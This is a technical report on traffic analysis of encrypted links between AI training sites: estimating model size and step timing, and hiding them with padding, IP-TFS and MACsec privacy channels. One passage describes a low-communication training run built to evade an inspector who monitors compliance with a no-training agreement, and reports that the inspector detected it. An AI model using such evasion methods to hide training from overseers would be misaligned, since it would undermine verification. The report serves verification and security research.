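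*AMD Instinct Network Traffic, Congestion Trends, and Harmonics in Scale-Out Networks* (Varble and Soundar, 2026), a post for the chipmaker AMD, describes a network that is heavily loaded while chips exchange results and nearly idle while they compute. Each cycle lasts seconds to minutes. All this evidence comes from networks inside data centers, but the same rhythm should appear on a link between two sites that train synchronously.

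### What the machines send one another

Large models don't fit on one chip, so engineers split the work across chips by combining several forms of parallelism, each of which produces different traffic.

| Form of parallelism | What each chip or group of chips holds | What it sends | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A full copy of the model | Gradients | Once per step, toward the end |
| Pipeline | Some of the model's layers | Intermediate results to the next group, and gradients for those results back | Throughout the step, in small pieces of equal size |
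| Tensor | A slice of every layer | Partial results | Four times per layer for every piece of the batch |
| Expert | Some of the model's specialized parts, called experts | Intermediate results for the tokens that each expert handles | Before and after each expert layer |

Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, give a simple formula for the size of the intermediate results that a pipeline sends:

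intermediate results = tokens in the batch × model width × bytes per entry

The model's width is the number of values that represent each token as it passes through the layers.

Tensor parallelism accounted for more than 99 percent of the traffic in every test by Li and colleagues, but engineers usually confine it to the chips inside one machine. It would be too slow between distant sites. A model with 100 layers needs 400 exchanges for each piece of the batch, and light takes 5.5 milliseconds to cross 700 miles of fiber, so the chips would wait at least 2.2 seconds per piece just for the signals to travel. Expert parallelism also involves frequent exchanges, and its volume varies with the tokens. A link between sites is therefore most likely to carry gradients from data parallelism, or possibly the intermediate results of a pipeline.

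### Estimating the size of a model

Suppose each of two sites holds a copy of a model with P parameters, and each gradient entry takes b bytes. Each site first adds up the gradients from its own chips, so only one total has to cross the link in each direction. The sites can swap full totals, or each can send a different half of its total, add the half it receives to its own matching entries, and send back the sum. Either way, each site sends P × b bytes per step.

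According to Li and colleagues, when d copies pass data around a ring, each copy sends P × b × 2(d − 1)/d bytes. With two copies, this also comes to P × b bytes.

Now suppose the link has eight ports of 400 Gbit/s. An observer sees all eight fill in both directions for five seconds, go almost quiet for 25 seconds and fill again. The observer can reason as follows:

1. Eight ports at 400 Gbit/s for five seconds carry 16,000 gigabits, or 2 terabytes, in each direction.
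2. At two bytes per entry, 2 terabytes is the gradient of a model with one trillion parameters.
3. The bursts begin 30 seconds apart, so a training step takes 30 seconds.
4. At that pace, a 100-day run without interruptions has 288,000 steps.

The step time is the more precise of the two results. If the observer times the first and last bursts of an uninterrupted day to within a second, the error spread over 2,880 steps is less than a millisecond per step. Packet headers and encryption add only about 1 percent to the volume if the packets are large. Missing part of the link causes a larger error. An observer who saw only one of the eight ports, and didn't know about the others, would count 250 gigabytes and conclude that the model had 125 billion parameters.

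The observer could also estimate the run's computing power by guessing the batch size. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. If each step covers 60 million tokens, a one-trillion-parameter model needs 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations per step. An Nvidia H100 chip might sustain 400 trillion useful operations a second, so finishing a step in 25 seconds would take about 36,000 chips across the two sites. Any error in the guessed batch size changes this estimate proportionally, so a guess of 15 million tokens would give 9,000 chips.

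Many large models are also sparse, meaning they pass each token through only a few of their experts. The gradient covers every expert, so the size of the burst reflects the model's total size. A sparse model that used a tenth of its parameters for each token would need about a tenth as many chips as a dense model of the same total size, but their bursts would be the same size.

### What widens the estimate

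Developers' technical reports often leave out how they divided the work and connected the chips, as Avesani and colleagues note. An observer would have to guess both, and the same 2-terabyte burst fits very different models depending on the guess.

| How the sites exchange data | Bytes sent each way per parameter | Parameters implied by a 2-terabyte burst |
|---|---|---|
| Four-byte gradients | 4 | 500 billion |
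| Two-byte gradients | 2 | 1 trillion |
| One-byte gradients | 1 | 2 trillion |
| Two-byte gradients, in one ring through many copies at both sites | Almost 4 | About 500 billion |
| Two-byte data, with the model sharded across both sites | 3 | About 670 billion |
| Only the largest tenth of the gradient's entries, each with its position | 0.6 | 3.3 trillion |

The ring doubles the traffic because the copies don't sum their gradients within each site first. With many copies, the factor 2(d − 1)/d approaches 2, so the link carries nearly twice the size of one copy's gradients in each direction.

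When a model is sharded across two sites, each stores only half of it and must send that half to the other for the forward pass (when the model makes its predictions) and usually again for the backward pass (when the chips compute gradients). Each site then sends half of the gradients as well. At two bytes per value, this totals three bytes per model parameter in each direction, and more if the software repeats the process for several pieces of the batch. Sharding within a site changes which chips send the gradients but not how much data crosses the link.

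The last row of the table shows the estimate with compression, assuming two bytes for each value and four for its position. Stronger compression would mean an even larger model, so the size of the burst doesn't set a firm upper limit on the model's size.

Software can also overlap communication with computing. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first, so the last layers' gradients are ready early and the chips can send them while they compute the rest. In a model divided into pipeline stages, synchronization runs stage by stage from the last to the first, according to *Beyond Traffic Matrix*. The overlap stretches the burst without changing its size. If the 2 terabytes took 15 seconds to cross instead of five, the ports would run at a third of their capacity and the observer would count the same total.

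Traffic would be much harder to interpret if the exchange overlapped completely with computation. Spread over the full 30 seconds, the same exchange would be a steady 533 Gbit/s in each direction, with no visible steps. That rate fits a model of 333 billion parameters with ten-second steps as well as one of two trillion with 60-second steps. Synchronous training normally leaves a gap in the traffic, however, because the chips can't begin a step until they have the update from the last one, and they have no new gradients to send during the forward pass.

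Pipeline parallelism could mislead an observer even more. Suppose the first half of a model's layers is at one site and the second half at the other, the model is 16,384 values wide, and each step covers 60 million tokens at two bytes per value. Each site then sends almost exactly 2 terabytes per step, even though no parameter gradients cross the link. An observer should be able to tell from the timing, because a pipeline sends many small pieces throughout the step instead of one large burst.

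Without other information, the burst could come from a model with anywhere from about 250 billion parameters (four-byte gradients in a ring) to several trillion. Someone who knew the developer's usual methods could estimate the size much more precisely. An observer can also notice a change without making any assumptions. If the bursts double in size, the developer has changed the model or the way it trains.

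### LLMPrism, which saw every flow

The closest published demonstration is *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), from Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Huawei Cloud wanted to diagnose slow training jobs, but customers on such platforms rent machines without telling the provider what they run on them. The paper describes a system designed to reconstruct the jobs from network records alone. The provider has used it since October 2024.

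Switches in the platform mirror parts of the packets to a separate server. The resulting flow records also list the switches that each flow passed through. LLMPrism processes them in four stages:

1. It finds the jobs. Two GPUs that exchange data must belong to the same job, so the system merges them into a group and repeats this for every flow. Tensor parallelism inside a machine never reaches the switches, which can leave one job split into several groups. The system therefore consults a map of the platform and merges groups that occupy exactly the same set of machines.
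2. It identifies the parallelism between each pair of GPUs. Flows follow one another closely within a step and pause between steps, so a statistical method called changepoint detection can find the boundaries. The system then counts the different flow sizes in each step. A pipeline pair typically has one size, and a data-parallel pair has several. To correct mistakes, the system uses the fact that if A shares gradients with B, and B with C, then A and C belong to the same data-parallel group.
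3. It reconstructs each GPU's timeline. The end of a data-parallel exchange marks the end of a step, and the system treats the time between exchanges as computing.
4. It looks for faults, flagging steps or groups that take unusually long and switches that carry data unusually slowly. In one case, the average rate through some switches had fallen to between 30 and 60 Gbit/s, against a normal range of 100 to 180.

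From one minute of records from a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, the researchers found 19 training jobs, which they confirmed with the jobs' owners. They tested the second stage on five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each. Using one minute of data, the system correctly labeled 96 percent of the pairs before the correction step and all of them after it. The researchers also ran a job on 1,024 GPUs and compared the reconstructed timeline with the software's own logs. The error was within 0.3 percent.

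These results are strong, but they come from a small number of jobs, all from internal customers, because privacy rules kept the researchers from checking anyone else's. The larger problem for an outsider is that LLMPrism had the addresses at both ends of every flow and the platform's map. An encrypted tunnel between two sites combines thousands of flows under one pair of addresses. The first two stages fail because the observer has no groups of GPUs to merge and can't count the flow sizes between a pair of GPUs.

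Finding the step boundaries is more promising because changepoint detection needs only a series of measurements over time, so it could run on a tunnel's total load. The 0.3 percent error would not apply there, though, because it is for timelines of individual GPUs.

### Training and inference on four GPUs

Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, needs far less communication between machines than training does. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested whether an inspector could use this difference to enforce an agreement not to train new models. They connected two machines, each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs, over a 100 Gbit/s link and read the traffic counters every 15 seconds.

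The training runs used Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, and a smaller sparse model from the Mixtral family. The inference runs generated text, images and short videos.

| Workload | Traffic between the two machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | About 1 GB/s in one comparison, 2 to 3 GB/s in the main tests |
| Text inference | About 10 kB/s |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |
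| Training that synchronized every 500 steps | None for long periods, then peaks of 150 to 200 MB/s |

In a direct comparison, training produced about 100,000 times as much traffic as text inference. The estimated ratio is about the same for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model with 671 billion parameters. Its gradient is 1.342 terabytes at two bytes per entry, so with ten-second training steps, a copy of the model would send about 134 GB/s. A group of 72 GPUs running inference would need about 1.4 MB/s.

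The run that synchronized every 500 steps used a low-communication method called DiLoCo and was meant to evade the inspector. The method cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts still far exceeded inference traffic, and an alarm set at 1 MB/s easily detected them. Loading a model for inference also exceeded that limit, but it sends data in only one direction, while training sends data both ways.

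The gap between training and inference traffic is wide enough that it probably holds on a link between sites. Even if 1,000 of those 72-GPU groups at one site served requests that arrived at the other, they would need only 1.4 GB/s, against an average of 67 GB/s for the one-trillion-parameter example. But the experiment used four GPUs and small models, and the text model ran on a single machine, so little data needed to pass to the other one. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call for tests with production workloads, which might include transfers that make training and inference harder to tell apart.

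Each exchange took milliseconds, so the 15-second readings showed a flat line even though the real traffic came in spikes. To see a repeating pattern, an observer needs more than two readings per cycle. One reading a second would be ample for 30-second steps, but a carrier's one-minute flow records would be too coarse.

### Recognizing model types in federated learning

Federated learning trains one model on many people's devices without collecting their data. In each round, a server sends the model to the devices, which train it on their own data and send back updates. Each device's traffic follows a cycle of download, pause and upload, much like the traffic between two training sites but with far less data. Several small studies have tried to identify the type of model from this traffic without decrypting it. Most distinguish convolutional networks, often used for images, from recurrent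 networks, used for sequences such as sensor readings.

Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*, simulated the server and devices on a single computer. They trained three classifiers on 16 traffic recordings and tested them on 23 others. One classifier labeled all 23 correctly, and the other two made one mistake each, for an accuracy of 95.65 percent. A classifier with a true error rate of about 12 percent could still get a perfect score on so few recordings. The researchers acknowledge that their classifiers probably fit the recordings too closely.

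A follow-up, *FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), used real Wi-Fi and three devices: a small Nvidia computer, a Windows laptop and a MacBook. It analyzed stretches of encrypted traffic lasting about 250 to 300 seconds. It reports F1 scores, which combine false alarms and missed cases into a number between 0 and 1, of 0.98 to 0.99 when the system had seen every model type in training. When some types were unfamiliar, the scores were about 0.91 for convolutional networks and 0.88 for recurrent ones. The paper doesn't state how many recordings were used, so the reliability of these scores is hard to judge.

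The classifiers may also have scored well by detecting something simpler than the type of model, such as the size of the updates or the time between them. An update takes about four bytes per parameter, so ResNet-18, an image model with roughly 11 million parameters, sends about 45 megabytes, while a small recurrent network sends much less. The two types of model also trained on different kinds of data.

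In *FLINT*, Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026) moved to a 5G network, where an eavesdropper can't see packets but can read the base station's unencrypted instructions about which device may transmit and how much. They added transformers, the type of model behind today's large language models, and used three devices and 300-second windows. The average F1 score was 0.930, compared with 0.834 for an adapted version of FLARE that used simpler statistics. Most of the improvement came from describing the rhythm of the rounds more fully and filling in missed transmissions. Even when the updates were padded to a fixed size, the attack correctly identified 79.8 percent of the windows.

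The 5G system was supposed to reject any traffic that didn't come from one of its three model types, but it wrongly accepted 88.9 percent of the windows containing unfamiliar traffic. This failure matters more than the high score on familiar models because an observer of a real link can't be sure that the traffic belongs to a known category. Shuvo and colleagues don't give the number of windows either.

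In *Fingerprinting AI Applications and Phases in Edge-Assisted Distributed Learning and Inference*, Oyaniyi, Mallik and colleagues tried to identify what a device was doing rather than which model it had. In tests on one server and two small Nvidia computers, their system distinguished learning from inference with 100 percent accuracy. It sorted learning traffic into four phases (downloading, training, uploading and evaluating the model) with 95.9 percent accuracy, and most errors confused downloading with evaluating. The thousands of traffic samples came from only three devices and three models, so they were much less varied than their number suggests.

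For a link between training sites, the phases matter more than the model types, because a rival developer would already assume that a frontier language model is some kind of transformer.

### What an observer of one tunnel could learn

The start of a run should be the easiest thing to detect. One site may first send the starting weights to the other. After that, bursts of nearly equal size cross in both directions at regular intervals, a pattern that backups and most other bulk transfers don't produce. But engineers run short trials before committing to a long run, so an observer might need several days to be sure that the long run had begun.

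Failures are also visible in the traffic, because a fault that stops either site stops the exchange between them, and the bursts cease. If the bursts return with the same size and spacing, the run has resumed. If they don't, the run has finished, moved elsewhere or been abandoned, and the traffic may not show which. An observer also can't tell from a missing burst which site failed, because both stop sending together. Less serious faults would lengthen the time between bursts, much as they lengthened the steps that LLMPrism flagged.

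Counting bursts overstates a run's progress, because after a failure the sites return to the last checkpoint and repeat the steps since then. Suppose the sites save a checkpoint every 30 minutes and faults stop the run ten times a day. With 30-second steps, each restart repeats about 30 steps on average, so roughly a tenth of the day's bursts are repeats. A patient observer could correct for this by estimating how often the sites save checkpoints.

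The scale of the run is harder to determine. The observer can distinguish a 10-billion-parameter model from a one-trillion-parameter model under most plausible assumptions, but probably can't distinguish one trillion from two. The number of chips is even more uncertain because it depends on the batch size and how sparse the model is.

Traffic can change when developers move a model from one stage of training to the next. A larger batch spaces the bursts further apart without changing their size. Doubling it would lengthen the quiet period in the example from 25 to 50 seconds. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights would shrink the bursts to a small fraction of their size. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers between updates, so the gaps would probably be longer and less regular. An observer would see the change but might mistake a new stage for a routine adjustment.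 Traffic volume and timing don't show how well the model performs.

Two jobs sharing one link would complicate all of these inferences. If one had 30-second steps and the other 37-second steps, their bursts would drift in and out of alignment. Fourier analysis, which separates a signal into its repeating components, might recover both step times. Varble and Soundar suggest Fourier analysis for training networks but say that applying it directly to network traffic is an open research area.

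### What nobody has tested

Researchers have studied encrypted traffic between chatbots and their users much more than traffic from training runs that span data centers. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes how an eavesdropper can use packet sizes and timing to infer whether a conversation is about a chosen topic. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) provides a large collection of labeled traffic from chatbots and AI agents for comparing such attacks. No similar public collection seems to exist for multi-data-center training runs.

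No one appears to have published the decisive experiment, in which an analyst sees only the total load of an encrypted tunnel between two sites and has to estimate the model's size, step time and failures. LLMPrism used individual flows, Sarbakysh and Moskvin used four GPUs, and the federated-learning studies used a handful of small devices. It is therefore unknown how accurately an outsider could estimate these from a real link with overlapping communication, compressed gradients and several jobs at once.

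A company that runs an encrypted link between AI data centers could easily test what traffic volume and timing reveal about a training run. It could record the link's load once a second for a week, give the recording to an analyst who knows nothing about the jobs, and compare the analyst's estimates with the training logs.

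## Padding and constant-rate traffic

An observer can count training steps or estimate a model's size only because the load on the link changes. If the encryptors send packets of one size at one rate, whether or not the sites have anything to exchange, the load no longer follows the training run. Optical encryption that covers the filler between packets achieves this against someone who taps the fiber. An operator needs other ways to hide the load if the tunnel crosses a carrier's routers, if the carrier's switches decrypt the optical layer, or if MACsec is the only encryption on the line.

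### Padding packets and sending dummy ones

IPsec has had basic tools for hiding traffic patterns since 2005. Every ESP packet has a padding field, but it holds at most 255 bytes, which Kent considers too few for this purpose. His standard therefore adds a separate kind of padding, limited only by the size of the packet. The sending encryptor puts this padding after the original packet. The original packet's header gives its length, so the receiving encryptor can find where the real data ends and discard the rest.

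Padding hides packet sizes but not the pauses between packets. An encryptor can fill those pauses with dummy packets, which carry a marker inside the encrypted part. The receiving encryptor finds the marker and discards the packet, but an observer can't tell it from a real one. An operator can send dummies at random moments, or keep the rate constant by sending one whenever no real packet is ready.

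Kent calls a constant rate the most secure choice but doubts it is practical for a site with several tunnels, because each one permanently takes up a share of the site's capacity. A site that keeps constant-rate tunnels to nine others over one 400 Gbit/s port can give each only 44 Gbit/s, even when the other eight are idle. Two sites that train one model together need only one tunnel, so this objection hardly applies to them.

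Another weakness of the old tools is that each outer packet can hold only one original packet, however small. Suppose both sites are sending gradients in 9,000-byte outer packets, and each acknowledges every second packet it receives with a 40-byte reply. Padding makes each reply as large as a gradient packet, so replies take up a third of the outgoing traffic, and a burst that would have lasted four seconds lasts six.

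### Cutting and repacking packets

IP Traffic Flow Security (IP-TFS) removes this waste by letting an outer packet hold several small packets, or part of a large one. Its specification, RFC 9347, is *Aggregation and Fragmentation Mode for Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (Hopps, 2023). It works as follows:

1. The operator chooses a bandwidth and an outer packet size. Dividing one by the other gives the sending rate. For 400 Gbit/s and 9,000 bytes, it is about 5.6 million packets per second, or one every 0.18 microseconds.
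2. The encryptor treats the waiting packets as one continuous stream of bytes. It fills each outer packet from the stream, cuts the last original packet wherever the space runs out, and continues it in the next outer packet.
3. A four-byte header inside the encrypted part records where the next original packet begins. If an outer packet is lost, the receiver can use this to find its place again.
4. If the stream runs dry, the encryptor fills the remaining space with padding. If there is nothing to send at all, it sends a packet of pure padding.
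5. The receiving encryptor puts the outer packets in order, reassembles the originals and sends them on.

Hopps gives an example with five packets of 750, 750, 60, 240 and 3,000 bytes. Each outer packet has room for 1,400 bytes of data, so the five packets fill three outer packets and part of a fourth, which the encryptor fills with 800 bytes of padding. An observer sees four packets of the same size at equal intervals.

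Packing makes losses worse. In this example, the second outer packet holds the end of one 750-byte packet, all of the 60-byte and 240-byte packets, and the beginning of the 3,000-byte packet. Losing it destroys four of the five original packets, which the sender then has to retransmit. On a training link with large packets, most losses would destroy two originals instead of one, which matters little if losses are rare.

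IP-TFS also prevents most leaks through the outer header. An encryptor using it never copies the don't-fragment flag, and by default it should not copy the priority marking either. Despite Briscoe's restriction on that setting, it should mark every outer packet as not supporting ECN, because one outer packet may hold several originals with different markings. Since these fields and the packet length are fixed, a compromised machine inside the site can no longer use them to signal. The visible packet counter still rises, but at a rate that doesn't depend on the training run.

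### The overhead comparison

Hopps compares the bytes that each method adds, as a share of the original packet.

| Original packet | Padding, 1,500-byte outer packets | IP-TFS, 1,500-byte outer packets | Padding, 9,000-byte outer packets | IP-TFS, 9,000-byte outer packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bytes | 3,515% | 4.02% | 22,265% | 0.65% |
| 576 bytes | 151% | 4.02% | 1,453% | 0.65% |
| 1,442 bytes | 0.3% | 4.02% | 520% | 0.65% |
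| 1,500 bytes | 100% | 4.02% | 496% | 0.65% |
| 8,942 bytes | 17.4% | 4.02% | 0.0% | 0.65% |
| 9,000 bytes | 16.7% | 4.02% | 100% | 0.65% |

The padding figures jump because a packet slightly too large for one outer packet needs two. The table also understates padding's overhead where padding appears better than IP-TFS. For packets that fit in one outer packet, the padding figures leave out the 54 bytes of ordinary IPsec headers, while the IP-TFS figures include them. With those headers counted, both methods add 58 bytes to a 1,442-byte packet.

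The comparison covers the packing of real data but leaves out the filler that either method sends when the sites have nothing to exchange. On a training link, that filler adds far more overhead than inefficient packing does. The advantage of IP-TFS comes from how it packs acknowledgments and other small packets, so it is only slightly more efficient than the older method if nearly all the traffic consists of gradient packets that exactly fit the outer ones.

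Packing adds a slight delay to each packet because the receiver must wait for the whole outer packet. On a 10 Gbit/s link with 9,000-byte packets, Hopps puts this delay at no more than about 7.2 microseconds. At 400 Gbit/s it would be about 0.18 microseconds, far too little to affect training.

### When the network is congested

A tunnel that never slows down can crowd out other traffic, so Hopps restricts the fixed rate to paths that the user fully controls. Dark fiber meets this condition. A wavelength service is less clear, because the carrier controls it but no other customer's traffic competes for the capacity. Hopps also recommends a circuit breaker that shuts the tunnel down and raises an alarm if heavy losses persist for a set time.

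On any other path, the encryptor must use the congestion-controlled mode. The packets stay the same size but their rate falls when the network loses packets and rises again when it recovers. The receiving encryptor reports the losses at least once per round trip. Hopps recommends an existing algorithm for setting the rate without requiring it. When losses are rare, its formula is approximately:

packets per second = 1 ÷ (round-trip time × √(2p/3))

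Here p is the fraction of packets lost, assuming the losses are isolated. Between sites 700 miles apart, a round trip takes at least 11 milliseconds. If the network loses one packet in a million, the formula allows about 111,000 packets per second, which is 8 Gbit/s with 9,000-byte packets. A 400 Gbit/s tunnel would stay full only if the network lost no more than one packet in 2.5 billion, or about one every seven and a half minutes. The recommended design suits an office connection better than a training link, although an operator could use a more aggressive algorithm or run many tunnels in parallel.

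This mode leaks some information, because anyone on the path can see the rate change. Hopps argues that this is harmless as long as the changes come from network congestion and not from the traffic inside the tunnel. That condition can fail indirectly, for example if each training step also triggers a large upload outside the tunnel over the same carrier connection. The upload causes congestion, which slows the tunnel, so the tunnel's rate reveals the timing of the steps. Hopps advises using the fixed rate where the protected traffic could affect congestion predictably, but the fixed rate is available only on a path the user controls.

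### The Ethernet version

MACsec has a similar extension, IEEE's *802.1AEdk* (2023), which hides the sizes and addresses of Ethernet frames by placing one or more of them, with padding, inside a larger encrypted frame. The text became an international standard in November 2024 as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Telecommunications and exchange between information technology systems* (2024).

*MAC Privacy Protection Overview* (Fedyk and Seaman, 2022) describes two ways of sending that devices must support. A privacy frame wraps one original frame, pads it if necessary and is sent immediately, so an observer can still see the bursts. A privacy channel sends fixed-size frames at regular intervals and packs data into them much as IP-TFS does. The administrator assigns traffic to either method, or to neither, according to its priority. Turning on "MAC privacy" therefore doesn't guarantee a constant rate. To get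 one on a training link, the administrator has to assign the gradients to a privacy channel.

The design assumes fixed links with guaranteed bandwidth, where privacy channels do not need a congestion-controlled mode. Protection also ends wherever MACsec ends, so a router between the sites can see the sizes and timing of the original frames.

*MAC Privacy protection* (Seaman, 2020), a draft for the standard, warns that fine-tuning or temporarily adjusting the frame size and timing can reveal what kinds of traffic the user expects. Another draft, *MAC Privacy protection in Systems* (Seaman, 2020), therefore allows at most two privacy channels, one of them for urgent traffic. Giving every type of traffic its own constant rate would require more reserved capacity than mixing all the traffic together. The same draft gives each physical link in a bundle its own channel. A site with eight 400 Gbit/s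 ports would run eight constant streams, and an observer couldn't tell which of them carried data at a given moment.

### What the available software does

Linux gained part of RFC 9347 in 2025. In strongSwan, a widely used IPsec program, administrators select the feature as a mode called "iptfs" (*AGGFRAG Mode / IP-TFS (RFC 9347)*). The name is misleading, because the Linux kernel, which handles the packets, only combines small packets and splits large ones. It does not pad packets to a fixed size or send them at a constant rate. In *Add IP-TFS mode to xfrm*, his description of the Linux code, Hopps (2024) calls the sending rate "demand driven", meaning that the tunnel carries no traffic when the sites have nothing to send.

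Switching to the new mode could leave an administrator with less protection than before, because it doesn't work with strongSwan's older padding option and packets are no longer padded. If the other site doesn't support the new mode, strongSwan falls back to an ordinary tunnel. Measuring the tunnel's traffic during a quiet period is a more reliable way to find out what it reveals than checking the setting.

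The feature has nonetheless spread. The Libreswan Project (2025) added support for RFC 9347 to its IPsec program in February of that year, though on Linux it depends on the same kernel. Debian, a popular version of Linux, packaged the first strongSwan release with the mode in August. Both programs could offer real constant-rate tunnels fairly quickly if the kernel's developers added the missing parts.

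A complete version has existed since at least 2021. *IP Traffic Flow Security* (Hopps, 2022), a late draft of RFC 9347, describes open-source software that Hopps's company, LabN Consulting, built on VPP, a fast packet-processing program. The company tested it with variable-rate traffic, sudden impulses and random bursts. It used precise time stamps to check that the timing of the outer packets did not depend on the load inside. This check matters because an encryptor that sends packets slightly late when busy would reveal the bursts.

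LabN tested tunnels at 10 Mbit/s to 10 Gbit/s on a small appliance. On large servers it tested "multiple 10GE tunnel rates", which probably means a few tens of gigabits per second. The one-trillion-parameter example uses 3,200 Gbit/s in each direction, or as much as 320 tunnels of 10 Gbit/s. Dedicated chips could certainly go faster than this software, but nobody seems to have published a test of IP-TFS or a privacy channel at 400 Gbit/s.

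### What the filler costs

Suppose a tunnel sends at a constant rate R for a time T, and useful data makes up a share u of what it sends. The tunnel sends R × T bytes in total, of which u × R × T are useful and (1 − u) × R × T are filler. Dividing one by the other gives the cost:

filler per useful byte = (1 − u) ÷ u

A constant-rate link sends 0.25 bytes of filler for each useful byte when useful data fills 80 percent of its capacity, and 0.11 bytes at 90 percent. The ratio grows without limit as the useful share approaches zero, because a tunnel that stays on between training runs sends only filler.

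Synchronous training needs much more filler because its traffic is bursty. The sites that compute for ten seconds and then exchange 200 gigabytes in four seconds use the link for four of every 14 seconds, so they need 2.5 bytes of filler per useful byte, or 500 gigabytes per step in each direction. The one-trillion-parameter run, with five-second bursts every 30 seconds, needs five bytes of filler per useful byte.

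If the sites can't compute and send at the same time, the formula becomes simpler: the filler per useful byte equals the computing time divided by the sending time. An operator can therefore save filler by choosing a lower constant rate, but each exchange then takes longer. For the 200-gigabyte gradient and ten seconds of computing, ignoring packet headers, the figures are:

| Constant rate | Time to send the gradient | Length of a step | Filler per useful byte |
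|---|---|---|---|
| 800 Gbit/s | 2 s | 12 s | 5 |
| 400 Gbit/s | 4 s | 14 s | 2.5 |
| 200 Gbit/s | 8 s | 18 s | 1.25 |
| 100 Gbit/s | 16 s | 26 s | 0.63 |

Halving the rate from 400 to 200 Gbit/s halves the filler but lengthens each step by 29 percent, so a 100-day run would take 129 days. All the chips at both sites would sit idle for the extra time, which would be justified only if filler were extremely expensive.

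A low rate can also overflow the encryptor's queue. If machines inside the site send at 400 Gbit/s and the tunnel sends at 200 Gbit/s, the backlog grows by 25 gigabytes per second and would fill strongSwan's default one-megabyte queue in about 42 microseconds. The operator would have to slow the machines down before their packets reached the encryptor.

The cost of filler depends on the contract. On dark fiber or a leased wavelength, the company pays for capacity, so filler adds only the cost of the equipment and power needed to process packets around the clock. Other services charge by volume, and the link in the 14-second example sends 3.5 times as much data as it needs to. At an assumed price of one cent per gigabyte, its filler would cost about $31,000 a day in each direction, or $3.1 million over a 100-day run. That is large for a network bill, but small compared with the cost of running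 tens of thousands of chips for that long.

The operator can also send checkpoints, datasets and backups during the quiet periods. The encryptor sends filler only when it has no real data, so this traffic would replace filler without changing what an observer sees. If the sites in the 14-second example moved 300 gigabytes of such data during each quiet period, the filler would fall from 2.5 bytes per useful byte to 0.4. A router in front of the encryptor would have to prioritize gradients over this other data.

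### Padding only part of the traffic

Partial padding uses less bandwidth, and researchers have tested many versions of it against classifiers, mostly ones that try to identify which website someone is visiting through an encrypted connection. In an early study, *Peek-a-Boo, I Still See You*, Dyer, Coull and colleagues (2012) found that simple attacks defeated nine known defenses, including padding of the kind that IPsec allows. In one test, the defense made each website's packet sizes resemble another's, but an attacker who looked only at the total data sent each way could still tell two websites apart 98 percent of the time.

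Neural networks then made the attacks stronger. Sirinam, Imani and colleagues tested defenses for Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, in *Deep Fingerprinting* (2018). Their classifier identified more than 98 percent of undefended visits. It still identified over 90 percent when a defense called WTF-PAD filled conspicuous gaps with dummy packets, which increased the traffic by more than half. Walkie-Talkie, a defense that makes pairs of websites look alike, lowered the classifier's accuracy to 49.7 percent but required roughly a third more data and time.

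These results are old, and attackers now have better tools than the classifiers tested then. *AI-based Traffic Modeling for Network Security and Privacy* (Divakaran, 2025) surveys AI models that identify websites, devices and applications from encrypted traffic. Newer tests of defenses follow the same pattern. *Whisper Leak*, the 2025 study of chatbot traffic, tried random padding, grouping words together and inserting dummy packets, each of which weakened the attack without stopping it. Padding the updates to a fixed size did not stop the *FLINT* attack on federated learning either.

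Nobody seems to have tested partial padding on a link between training sites, but a simple calculation shows that some versions would not work. If an operator added a random amount of filler to each burst, from nothing to the size of the gradient, traffic would increase by half on average. An observer who collected 2,880 bursts in a day could use the smallest as an estimate of the true size, and on average it would be only about 0.03 percent too high. Random padding protects a single website visit better than a training run because the run repeats the same exchange thousands of times.

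Rounding every burst up to a fixed size is better, since the extra bytes never vary and the observer can't average them away. If the operator rounds up to the next power of two, the observer learns the gradient's size only to within a factor of two. But the observer already has about that much uncertainty, because they don't know the number of bytes per parameter. To hide more, the operator has to round up much further, and the observer can still see the time between bursts.

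Another option is to keep the bursts but put them on a fixed schedule. Kent mentions shaping real traffic to a chosen pattern and filling the gaps with dummy traffic. The encryptors could exchange 200 gigabytes every 15 seconds and send a burst of filler whenever the job had failed or finished. The extra second gives slow steps time to finish but makes training about 7 percent slower. This schedule would hide failures, restarts and the end of the run with much less filler than a constant rate needs, but an observer would still see a plausible gradient size and step time. It would suit an operator who cares more about hiding the run's progress than its scale, though no product appears to offer it.

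### What a constant rate still shows

Even perfect padding leaves the outer header readable, so an observer on the path knows which two encryptors are connected. The constant rate also reveals how much capacity the operator has reserved, though not whether the sites are using it. That capacity limits what the sites could be doing. At 400 Gbit/s, for example, they need at least 40 seconds to exchange a two-terabyte gradient.

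An observer can learn from any change in the rate. An operator who turns padding on only when a run starts, to avoid paying for filler between runs, reveals when the run starts. Raising the rate for a larger model is nearly as revealing. The operator can avoid this by changing the rate on dates fixed in advance, or by raising it when new capacity becomes available, whether or not a job needs it yet. RFC 9347 permits tunnels whose rate varies but makes no claims about what they hide.

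Padding hides some outages but not others. If a fault stops the training job but the encryptors keep running, the filler continues and an observer sees no change. If a site loses power or someone cuts the fiber, the stream stops, and an observer can tell when the link failed and when it came back, but not whether a training run was using it.

Traffic outside the padded tunnel can reveal what the padding hides. Monitoring data, software downloads and engineers' remote logins may increase when a job fails, and some of that traffic probably uses other connections. Chips also draw more power when computing than when waiting, so someone who can measure a site's electricity supply might detect the training steps without observing the link.

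### Whether to pad everything

The argument against full padding is that the link's existence already reveals most of what an outsider wants to know. A company that joins two very large AI sites with terabits of private capacity obviously intends to use them together. Rivals can judge the scale of a run from public estimates of the chips at such sites, like Epoch AI's, at least as well as from the size of the traffic bursts.

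Padding is much more useful for hiding when a run began, how often it restarted and when it ended. A rival could use those dates to predict a product release, and a saboteur could use them to choose the most damaging moment for an attack. Former employees and suppliers may also know the dates, but they can't report every failure as it happens. An operator who considers this information harmless has little reason to use full padding.

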